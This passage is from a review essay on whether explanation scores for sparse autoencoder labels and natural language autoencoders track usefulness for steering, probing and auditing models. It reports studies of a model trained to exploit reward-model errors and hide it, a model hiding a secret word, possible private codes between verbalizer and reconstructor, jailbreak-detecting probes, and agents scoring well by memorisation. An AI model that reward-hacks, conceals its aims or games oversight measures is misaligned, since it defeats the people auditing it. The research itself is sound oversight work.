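The highest of 30 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.04 standard deviations above the average. The SAE with the best explanation score out of 30 should therefore be 0.45 × 2.04, or about 0.9 standard deviations, better than average at steering. That is a bit less than half of the improvement we would get by choosing on steering itself. About one time in six, choosing by explanation score would give us an SAE that steers worse than average.

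The score is more useful for choosing which SAEs to test. Under the same assumptions, a group that ran the steering test on only the five SAEs with the best explanation scores, and kept the one that did best, would gain about 1.7 standard deviations with a sixth of the testing. Testing five SAEs picked at random would gain about 1.2.

These figures assume that the relationship is equally strong among the highest scorers. A long search ends up in that group, and nobody has checked the relationship there. They also don't account for noise in the steering scores. Each score is based on five answers per feature, so noise has probably lowered the correlation, and the true gain could be somewhat larger. Noise in the explanation score needs no correction, because anyone choosing by that score would have the same noise. The gain is also statistically uncertain, ranging from 0.5 to 1.25 across the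 interval for τ.

The average also hides large differences between sparse and dense SAEs.

| Active features per token | τ | Implied correlation | Gain from taking the top scorer of 30 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.7 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.2 |

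Each row is based on only 15 SAEs, and only the top row is clearly different from chance, but the overall decline is obvious. One possible reason is the explanation test itself. When 50 of 16,384 features are active per token, a random window of 21 tokens will rarely activate a given feature, but when 820 are active, the average feature could easily fire in more than half of the random windows. That makes the scorer's task quite different, so the score may mean something else.

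Averaged over the six rows, τ is 0.165, a gain of only about 0.5 standard deviations, and its interval just includes zero. This number is more relevant to a researcher who has settled on a sparsity level and wants the best design, although the rows also mix three language models. The relationship also varied by model, from 0.22 on Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 on Qwen, and was slightly negative for one of the five designs, the Gated SAE.

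### The features that steer best

Most features in an SAE steer badly, whatever their labels, so Wang and colleagues looked for a quick way to find the ones that steer well. They prompted the model with "From my experience," amplified one feature tenfold, and measured how much the log-probability of the most likely next token changed. They treated features that caused a big change in either direction as candidates for steering.

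This test ignores the label completely, and selecting features with it raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. These figures are somewhat inflated, because several sets of candidates were tried for each SAE and only the one that steered best was kept. The paper also reports a 52.5% improvement over the best earlier selection method, but its averages for the three models work out to about 30%. Even so, choosing the right features within an SAE seems to matter a great deal for steering.

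They also say that the correlation with explanation scores vanishes among the features that steer best, and that for those features interpretability is at best irrelevant. They base this on a τ of −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. But this τ compares an SAE's explanation score with its percentage gain from selection, not with how well the selected features steer. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's from 0.10 to 0.25. The first SAE steers better both before and after selection, but the second has the larger percentage gain, 150% against 100%. If explanation scores correlate with the starting level and are unrelated to the gain, they may well still correlate with the final level.

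The explanation score in this comparison is also an average over 100 random features. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the selected features had better or worse labels than the rest, so their most striking claim has the weakest support.

Wu and colleagues come closer to a direct test on individual features. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that did or did not express each one. The feature that carried the label told the two kinds of text apart with an AUC of only 0.695. When they instead chose the SAE feature that best separated a set of training examples, the AUC rose to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

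### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

A feature's activity depends only on the network's layers up to the one the SAE reads, while its effect on the output depends on the later layers. If you replaced every later layer, the feature would still fire on the same texts and its label would get the same explanation score. Activity and effect may still be correlated, because training shaped all the layers together, but this isn't guaranteed.

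Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, work out a version of this problem mathematically. The scores they study rank features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, using correlations, rank tests and the weights of simple classifiers. Like explanation scores, these use only observed activity, though they don't grade labels. In a small example, a network has two internal values that are always equal, and its output copies the second. The first value predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary data would not reveal this, however much was collected, because the two values never differ.

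Their alternative estimates the effect of a particular edit from the model's gradient, which gives the change in output per small change in each direction of activity:

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the change the edit makes to the activity, F is the output of interest (such as the log-probability of the right answer) and ∇F is its gradient. Computing the gradient for a prompt takes one backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training.

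Guo and colleagues tried this on four language models and eleven kinds of task, including capitals, antonyms and simple addition. In an example they picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that an activity-based method ranked first barely changed the probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

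When they switched off single features that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe was correct in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below chance because it read only the last token, so it often predicted no change for features that fire earlier in the prompt, and those predictions counted as wrong. A fairer comparison may be the 28 combinations of model and task where they looked for the feature with the strongest steering effect. The gradient ranked that feature first in 16 of them, and the activity-based importance score did so in 3.

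The gradient is accurate for small edits, but it was usually off by more than half when features were pushed to five times their highest observed activity. A large effect is also not necessarily the effect an engineer wants. Still, the gradient takes little enough compute to calculate for many features, and it measures something much closer to what an engineer needs to know.

### When scores rise and usefulness doesn't

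Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, changed how they trained SAEs and measured explanation scores, probing and editing before and after the change. Many language models have a few activation entries that take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction, using an arbitrary mixture of features that changes with every training run. On GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal damaged the model most had no counterpart in a second training run. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards.

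For each of eight models, they had one language model label the 100 most important features and another score the labels on detection. They also trained probes on 20 features to classify texts by sentiment, topic or emotion. In the editing test, they copied the values of five features from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". This table gives their results for the original training, then for the corrected version.

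| Model | Explanation score (AUC), important features | Successful edits | Change in probing accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0% → 26% | −0.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0% → 18% | +0.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0% → 67% | +1.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 → 0.76 | 0% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0% → 10% | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.74 | 32% → 32% | −0.2 |
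| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 77% → 75% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 → 0.77 | 56% → 64% | +0.3 |

Explanation scores rose a lot on five models and fell on two, while average probing accuracy changed by less than a point on every model. The two tests used different features, so this isn't clear evidence that the score improved without any benefit. The probes could choose from the whole SAE, and labels for 100 random features scored about the same before and after the correction. The correction mostly changed which features counted as important, so there was little reason to expect probing accuracy to improve.

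The edits used only features from the top of the ranking, so they make a better comparison. On the five models where the original scores were close to chance, none of the edits worked, but edits began to work on four of them once the scores rose. On the other three models, where the scores started at 0.76 or more, a fall of 0.09 made no difference to editing, and the one clear improvement in editing came with almost no change in the score. The sample is only eight models, and several of the editing results come from a single SAE. But the pattern fits the idea that a very low score is a useful warning and that differences between decent scores are a poor guide to how well edits will work.

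### SAEs against simpler methods

Even the best of thirty SAEs may not be good enough to use. Several groups have compared SAEs with simpler methods for the same job. They did not vary the explanation score, but their results show how much usefulness a score could select for.

In *AxBench*, SAE features had an average steering score of 0.165 out of 2, while prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. LoRA, which retrains a model with little compute by adding small adjustable parts, scored 0.615. The easiest way to make a steering direction, subtracting the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored 0.239. The same method was the best at detecting concepts, with an AUC of 0.942, though counting the words in a text reached 0.914. An extra 0.9 standard deviations would probably still leave a typical SAE far behind prompting.

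Kantamneni and colleagues studied detection on the 113 datasets that SAEBench later adopted. For each dataset, they tried five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the model's raw activity, and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the options. With plenty of clean data, the SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes made the average result on new data slightly worse. Adding them didn't help when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced either. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts were unlike the training texts, logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes.

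One of their examples shows how a good label can mislead. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature is not active on the French phrase. The label is accurate for ordinary English text and would deserve a high score on it, but someone who used the feature to set an alarm would not know that the alarm works only in English.

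Conversely, a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor reading the labels would have skipped it.

The researchers also used the labels to choose features for SAE probes on three tasks where the probes did poorly on unfamiliar texts. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank each probe's eight features by relevance, based on their labels, so that they could drop the ones that looked irrelevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, but on the third the probe seemed to need all eight features. The labels therefore helped a little, but the gains were much smaller than the loss in performance on unfamiliar texts.

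Kantamneni and colleagues found that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they improved the baseline. In one comparison, SAE probes that combined activity from all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. "We were initially tricked by promising results", they wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones were not significantly better for probing.

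In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a use closer to oversight. They trained probes to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, then tested them on other datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. A linear probe on the model's raw activity was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result, and Nanda later described a broader change of strategy in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

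Smith and colleagues also point out how the average explanation score can mislead. An SAE with 16,384 features that reads a list of 2,304 activations could use 2,304 meaningless features to copy the activations exactly and make each of the remaining 14,080 respond to one particular pair of words. If the labels for the word-pair features score 1 and those for the meaningless features score 0.5, the average is 0.93, although the SAE explains almost nothing. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature fires.

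### A partial reversal

Wu and colleagues blamed some of the poor steering on the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up with labels from people. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums, through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They scored matches with a version of F1 that counts false alarms as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so a feature that fires too broadly scores poorly. For each forum, they kept the 50 feature-tag pairs that scored highest.

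On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had on a different set of concepts in *AxBench*, though still not as well as prompting. Some of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also did better with these tags. But on the rating for whether the concept appears in the answer, the gap between the features and prompting nearly closed, which easier concepts alone would not explain.

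Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered out features with little effect on the output, but dropping that filter hardly changed the results. In their data, features that matched a concept well usually also produced it. This seems to contradict the *AxBench* result, where better detectors were no better for steering. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, including concepts the SAE may not have learned, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the closest matches. A stricter score and better labels may therefore predict usefulness much better than the usual explanation score.

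Their dense SAEs also steered about as well as their sparse ones, which they present as evidence against Wang and colleagues on sparsity. But Wang and colleagues found that the explanation score predicts steering less well among dense SAEs. That could be true even if dense SAEs steer as well as sparse ones.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Someone who favours SAEs could reply that all of these tests start with a concept a person has already thought of. If an overseer knows to look for harmful requests and has examples of them, a linear probe is the obvious tool. But a probe can't be trained without examples, so SAE labels might be more valuable for noticing a problem that nobody had in mind.

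There is some evidence for this. While preparing their harmful-request data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have done well without learning anything about harm. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset but often disagreed with the dataset's labels. When three language models voted on a sample of sentences, they marked about a quarter of those labels as wrong.

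However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the bad grammar judgements with logistic regression. In another dataset, where texts by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space, they could have spotted the flaw by running an ordinary classifier over a large body of text and reading what activated it most. An SAE still has the advantage of splitting what a classifier has learned into several parts, each with a readable label. But these findings were all about datasets, and an auditor wants to learn about the model.

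Explanation scores may be more useful for this kind of search than the steering results suggest. The label on the Italy feature would probably do badly on a detection test, so a low score could prompt someone to relabel it before an auditor relied on it. The living-room label would pass unless the test included French. None of these studies compared how many hidden problems people found with higher-scoring and lower-scoring labels, and we can't infer the answer from the 0.45 correlation with steering.

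## Have the scores changed what researchers build?

The weak link between explanation scores and usefulness matters mainly because researchers can act on the scores. They can train an explainer to write labels that score well, choose between designs by their scores, and publish the methods that score highest. These choices push the field towards higher scores, whether or not the explanations become more useful.

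OpenAI encouraged researchers to raise the scores from the start, saying in its 2023 announcement that it hoped they would develop techniques for "generating higher-scoring explanations". It also reported that scores rose when the network being explained had different activation functions (the simple functions, such as ReLU, that determine each neuron's output), so in principle a developer could raise the scores by changing that network instead of the explainer. OpenAI's researchers worried that an explanation might predict a neuron's activity in a way no person could follow, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, they checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations. But that check covered explanations from GPT-4, which nobody had trained to score well.

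### Training an explainer on its own scores

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an explainer this way in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They work at Transluce, a research lab, and wanted labels for all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and a scorer predicted the neuron's activity from each label. They kept the label with the best simulation score for each neuron and trained GPT-4o-mini to write labels like those. The trained explainer then wrote 25 labels for every neuron in the model, and they again kept the best-scoring one.

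The researchers also trained the scorer, because a large model would have been too slow for so many labels. The first version learned to predict activity from randomly chosen labels, and the final version learned from the labels the first had scored highest.

Selection helps when most of the candidate labels are bad. For one neuron, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. Luck seems to have played only a small part. For 100 neurons, the winning labels' scores differed by an average of 0.04 between the texts used for selection and fresh texts.

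The trained explainer averaged 0.61 on 100 neurons, against 0.55 for a human expert. The scorer had trained on labels from a similar explainer, which could have favoured the trained explainer, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but its lead was about the same in proportion. So the lead probably doesn't come from a quirk of the trained scorer, though both scorers are Llama models used in the same kind of test.

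The expert could also see the scores and rewrite labels to improve them, and averaged about three attempts per neuron, compared with the explainer's 25. The result therefore shows who is better at raising the score. Nobody gave the two sets of labels to other people to find out which was more useful.

Choi and colleagues also used the score to decide how the explainer would work. They marked active tokens with brackets instead of listing their strengths, showed the explainer one worked example instead of several, and left out step-by-step reasoning, because each choice scored better. These may all be good decisions, but the score was the only basis for them.

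They warn that a trained scorer can pick up patterns that people can't interpret, and so give higher scores to labels that people understand less well. They suggest training it on predictions that people make from the labels. In pilot experiments, they also found that steering needed labels that exclude related texts where the neuron is irrelevant. The score hardly tested for this, because it used 20 of the texts that most activated the neuron and only five random ones. They asked for a score that puts more weight on precision.

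### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses the score itself as its training signal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which was developed at Anthropic. An NLA writes a short text about all the activations at one token, rather than splitting them into features.

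It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer acts as the explainer, turning the activations h into a text z. The reconstructor acts as the scorer. It reads only z and tries to produce the original activations, giving a list ĥ. The verbalizer's reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

so a text earns more the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. The reconstructor trains at the same time, learning to turn these texts into the right activations. Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained,

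FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean of the activations. An FVE of 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and because the verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, they could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text did turn into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To address this, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They first trained both models on these guesses, then used a penalty to discourage the verbalizer from drifting too far from that starting point.

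Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. They still think enough optimisation would probably produce a code.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out another gap in the reward. The score compares the reconstruction with one activation and never with a set of candidates, so training doesn't require a text to rule out rival accounts. An auditor often needs a text that does, for example to tell whether a model that gave a false answer was mistaken or misleading the user. A text that fits both accounts could still earn a good reward.

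### Invented details and successful audits

NLA texts contain a lot of invented content. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed substantial and roughly constant throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined steadily. They advise readers to look for themes and to trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens.

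This kind of training can easily leave false details in a text. If the text names the wrong Korean king, the name still helps the reconstructor by indicating that the passage is about Korean history. When the team deleted individual claims, losing a true one hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, but losing a false claim on the right subject hurt more than losing an unrelated one. The reward therefore favours true claims somewhat, but it also favours false claims on the right subject.

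Even so, the texts became more informative. During training, NLAs for three Claude models improved on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

The audits are better evidence because they are much closer to what an overseer does. Anthropic's researchers took a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in earlier work to exploit known errors in reward models (the models that grade answers during training) and to hide this. They then had an AI agent look for the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. An SAE trained on similarly general data didn't help.

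However, the NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the individual odd behaviours, and an NLA that read a later layer didn't mention reward models. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours tools like NLAs.

Although the method optimises a score that rewards neither truth nor usefulness, it has also helped with a real problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

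### When the score rises and the text gets worse

It is less clear how much of this optimisation is good. A replication from the summer of 2026, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Between the warm start and the end of training, FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70, while the share of claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6%.

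The researchers then repeated the experiment but told Claude to write only false statements for the warm start. This NLA ended with an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the normal NLA's, but only 0.7% of its claims were true. A user who saw only the two FVEs would think the NLAs were about equally good.

Training does remove content that is merely useless. When the team added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start example, it disappeared from the NLA's texts within the first 100 of the 780 training steps. The sentence took up space but gave the reconstructor no information, because it was the same every time.

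The false NLA may have a high FVE because most of the score comes from a small part of the text. The last paragraph usually describes the final token, and Claude quoted that token correctly even when told to lie. An NLA trained on these last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. An auditor looking for a hidden aim would probably care more about the other paragraphs, which hardly affect the score.

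The accuracy of Anthropic's larger NLAs did not fall in the same way, and their claims were true much more often (64% for themes and 24% for details). The replication used one fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup for that model, so the decline may not occur in larger models.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closest to testing whether usefulness falls as the score rises. Mossing had also worked on the original NLAs. They followed 12 training runs on another small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave each NLA a set of tests as training went on. Some of these resembled auditing tasks:

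- Can a reader of the NLA's texts tell when the author of a passage was writing, even though Qwen does worse when asked directly?
- Can a reader tell whether a misleading hint caused Qwen's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question?
- Can a reader work out the secret word that a version of Qwen has learned to hide?

The reader was a language model. In another test, Qwen answered maths problems immediately, and the reader checked whether the NLA's text named a plausible method for reaching the answer.

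Scores on all the tests improved a lot in the first 100 training steps. After that, the reward kept improving up to step 500. Scores on the secret-word test also improved for most of training, but scores on the hint test stayed flat, and scores on the historical period and maths tests got worse. Anyone who used the reward to decide when to stop training would have ended up with an NLA that was worse at these last two tasks than an earlier version.

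They think the texts' limited length probably explains the decline. An NLA could write at most 150 tokens, so words that help the reconstructor gradually replace words that would help an auditor. One variant, which received the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Copying is a good way to earn the reward, but it is little help to an auditor, who already has the passage.

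Bazzani and Mossing also tried to fix the false claims with a second score. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the NLA made fewer of them by becoming vague. For a passage about a Korean language event, the standard NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley, while the penalised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was "likely" in a university setting. They then limited the extra reward to the last 50 steps of training. This made the claims considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

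This is evidence that a score can go up while usefulness goes down, but it is limited. It comes from one small model, scores on most of the tests did not decline, and a language model graded all of them. NLAs also differ from SAE labels because their explainer trains directly on the reward for hundreds of steps, so labels chosen from a few candidates may not get worse in the same way.

### Choosing designs by reconstruction and sparsity

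The best account of how a benchmark influenced research is about measures that predate explanation scores. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team judged progress mostly by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and later concluded that this had been a serious tactical mistake.

The team had hoped that SAEs would provide an interpretable description of any activation. It found designs with lower error, but nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a somewhat lower error would make possible. In the six months after an early and influential SAE paper, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it had hoped. It learned much more by testing SAE probes on harmful requests.

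A researcher who judged SAEs only by reconstruction could also have thrown away a good design, and the Matryoshka SAE may be an example.

DeepMind's account is one team's view in hindsight, given while arguing for a different strategy. The team doesn't say that the measures led it to build worse SAEs. The harm was lost time, because people improved a number that was a poor guide to what they wanted to know. This failure is milder than the one Goodhart's law describes, but it may be more common because it doesn't require anyone to exploit the measure.

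We have clear examples of researchers using explanation scores to choose prompts and explainers, but no comparable account of a team regretting it.

### Leaderboards and publication

A leaderboard ranks published systems by a score, so it strongly encourages researchers to publish whatever raises that score. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied the leaderboard for HotpotQA, which comes from an earlier branch of explanation research. On HotpotQA, a system reads passages from ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question, and explains its answer by picking the sentences that support it. The leaderboard score, joint F1, combines the accuracy of the answer with the overlap between the chosen sentences and those people had marked.

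Schuff and colleagues took ten systems from the leaderboard and added five artificial ones, such as a system with correct answers and random explanations. They recruited 75 people, five per system, and each person rated 25 answers and their explanations. The ratings included whether the explanation helped the person decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5.

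Schuff and colleagues then calculated the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings over a moving 12-month window of submissions. The correlations were moderately positive at first but later fell, in some cases below zero. They conclude that the score became less informative as researchers kept competing on it, in line with Goodhart's law.

I would not put much weight on this trend, because it comes from at most ten real systems. Even a window with five of them would give only ten pairs to compare, and reversing one pair would change Kendall's τ by 0.2. Later systems may also have been closer together in quality, which lowers a correlation even when the score works as well as before. The ratings are also opinions, and Schuff and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and others in which people preferred one decision aid but performed better with another.

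Published scores can also mislead when researchers aren't competing on a leaderboard. Suppose researchers try 20 equally good SAE designs and score 200 features for each. The noise in each design's average score, estimated from Chanin's results, is about 0.009, so the top-scoring design should beat the mean of all 20 by about 0.017 through luck alone. That is nearly as large as the 0.02 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found. If a paper reports only the top-scoring design, readers see an improvement that doesn't exist. Nobody knows how often this happens, because nobody has counted the designs that researchers tried and dropped.

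Hsia and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately inflate scores on an explanation benchmark. They did not show that the scores of published methods had been inflated this way, so the evidence for this route is the weakest of the three.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now design experiments, run them and write explanations with little human help. They can try far more options than a person can, so they are more likely to find one that scores well by mistake. Suppose one label in a thousand gets a high score only because the scorer makes a mistake. A person who tries ten labels has about a 1% chance of finding such a label, while an agent that tries 10,000 is almost certain to find one. If nobody reads the labels, the agent will keep that label.

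The process also loses the person's judgement. Someone who writes a prompt and rejects a strange label at the top of the ranking is correcting the score, probably without thinking of it that way. An agent may do the same, but only if its instructions or training give it a reason to.

One safeguard is to grade an agent against explanations that human experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found problems with it. Their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied circuits, which are groups of network components that carry out a task together. One such task is to finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

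The agent received the list of components in a circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could ask to see which earlier words a component attended to, or ask to replace the component's output with its output on another prompt and see how the model's answer changed. It made 6,382 such requests across six published circuits. GPT-5 then tried to match the agent's explanations to the ones in the original papers.

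The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess the answers to others from superficial cues. An agent can therefore score well without discovering anything, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a circuit nobody has studied.

Another result raises doubts about the grade. Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for explanations in one go. It did about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. Perhaps the fixed results already contained everything it needed, but the grade can't show whether an explanation came from good experiments or from guessing well.

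The published answers were not always right either. One paper described a component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks, and an agent trained on such grades would learn to repeat the mistake.

Haklay and colleagues found these problems by studying the agent's work closely, before anyone had optimised the agent against the grade. Their results don't show an agent getting worse through optimisation, but they do show that if researchers replace an explanation score with a measure of agreement with experts, the new measure can be exploitable too.

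### Testing whether selection does harm

So far, many of the people who built on these scores have also found their faults. Anthropic's team noticed the gibberish and changed the training, and DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority. Bazzani and Mossing published tests based on auditing tasks six months after the first NLA paper, which is much faster than the research on Italy's citation rules.

But people can correct only the faults they notice, and a label that is slightly too broad for an auditor's purposes is much harder to spot than gibberish. No study has yet tracked whether SAE labels become less useful as researchers push the score up.

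Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could have an explainer write 1,000 labels for each of several hundred features, then use one fixed scorer to pick each feature's best label out of 1, 10, 100 and all 1,000. This would produce four sets of labels for the same features, each more heavily selected than the last. They would then randomly assign the sets to people or auditing agents, who would use them for a task with a known answer, such as finding the feature that is active when a model hides something.

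The score would rise from set to set by construction, but success at the task might not. If success keeps rising too, selecting labels by score is useful. If it levels off at the best of 10, further selection wastes computing, and if it falls after that, further selection makes the labels worse for the task. A second, unrelated scorer would help explain a fall. If its scores also fell, selection would be favoring labels that the first scorer mistakenly rates highly. If its scores kept rising, the more likely problem would be that predicting activity is the wrong goal for the task.

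The study would need nearly 400 attempts with each set of labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the success rate from 50% to 60%. Agents could make most of these attempts, and a smaller group of people could make the rest to check that the labels affect people in the same way. Researchers should also repeat the test with an explainer trained on the score, comparing versions saved at different points in training, because the explainer could learn ways to raise the score that never appear in 1,000 samples.

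## Does judging explanations by downstream tasks solve the problem?

If a higher explanation score doesn't reliably mean a more useful label, researchers could measure usefulness directly. They would pick a downstream task with a checkable result, such as finding a flaw that someone has hidden in a model, and test whether people or AI agents do it better with the explanations than without them. Several prominent interpretability researchers now recommend this. Such tasks have already exposed weaknesses that the scores missed, but a task is also a proxy, because the models and planted flaws it uses may differ from those overseers will eventually face.

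### The case for tasks

The idea is older than explanation scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided the evaluation of explanations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing a real job. If the explanations are for doctors, the researchers measure whether the doctors make better diagnoses.
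- Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simpler task, such as reading an explanation and predicting what the model will output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal measure, such as sparsity, as a proxy for quality.

Explanation scores belong to the last level. The odd-one-out test that Paulo and Belrose gave to people is human-grounded, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a very similar test from research on topic models.

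They accepted formal measures, but thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, or while a method was still immature. To learn which measures can stand in for which tasks, they proposed a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. Each cell would show how well the method worked on the task, and patterns in the table would reveal which tasks need similar explanations. They guessed that this would depend a lot on how much time the user has, and on whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. Researchers have not yet filled in most of this table for SAE labels.

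Stephen Casper, a longstanding critic of the field's standards, worries more about researchers who judge by intuition whether their results make sense. This treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. People also find it easiest to recognise explanations of simple mechanisms, so relying on intuition will favour methods that find those, while the mechanisms that matter most for safety may be complicated. Intuition also encourages researchers to show their best examples, but overseers need methods that work well on average or in the worst case.

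Casper prefers tasks with known answers. In one experiment, he and his colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image network, each of which made the network misbehave when a picture contained a particular pattern. People then tried to identify each pattern in a multiple-choice test, using images produced by one of nine interpretability methods. None of the methods reached an average success rate of 50%, and combining all nine worked best.

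An explanation score avoids relying on intuition, but Casper also criticises numbers unrelated to anything an engineer would want to do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, similarly argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

### From a final goal to a task

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned this into a working routine. The team had decided to stop making it their main aim to fully reverse-engineer networks.

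Nanda starts with a final goal that would help advanced AI go well, which the team calls a North Star. One example is being able to make a model believe that nobody is testing it. The models that matter most don't exist yet, so researchers can't work on such a goal directly. Instead, they look for a proxy task, which is an objective task that they can attempt with today's models and that seems to track the goal.

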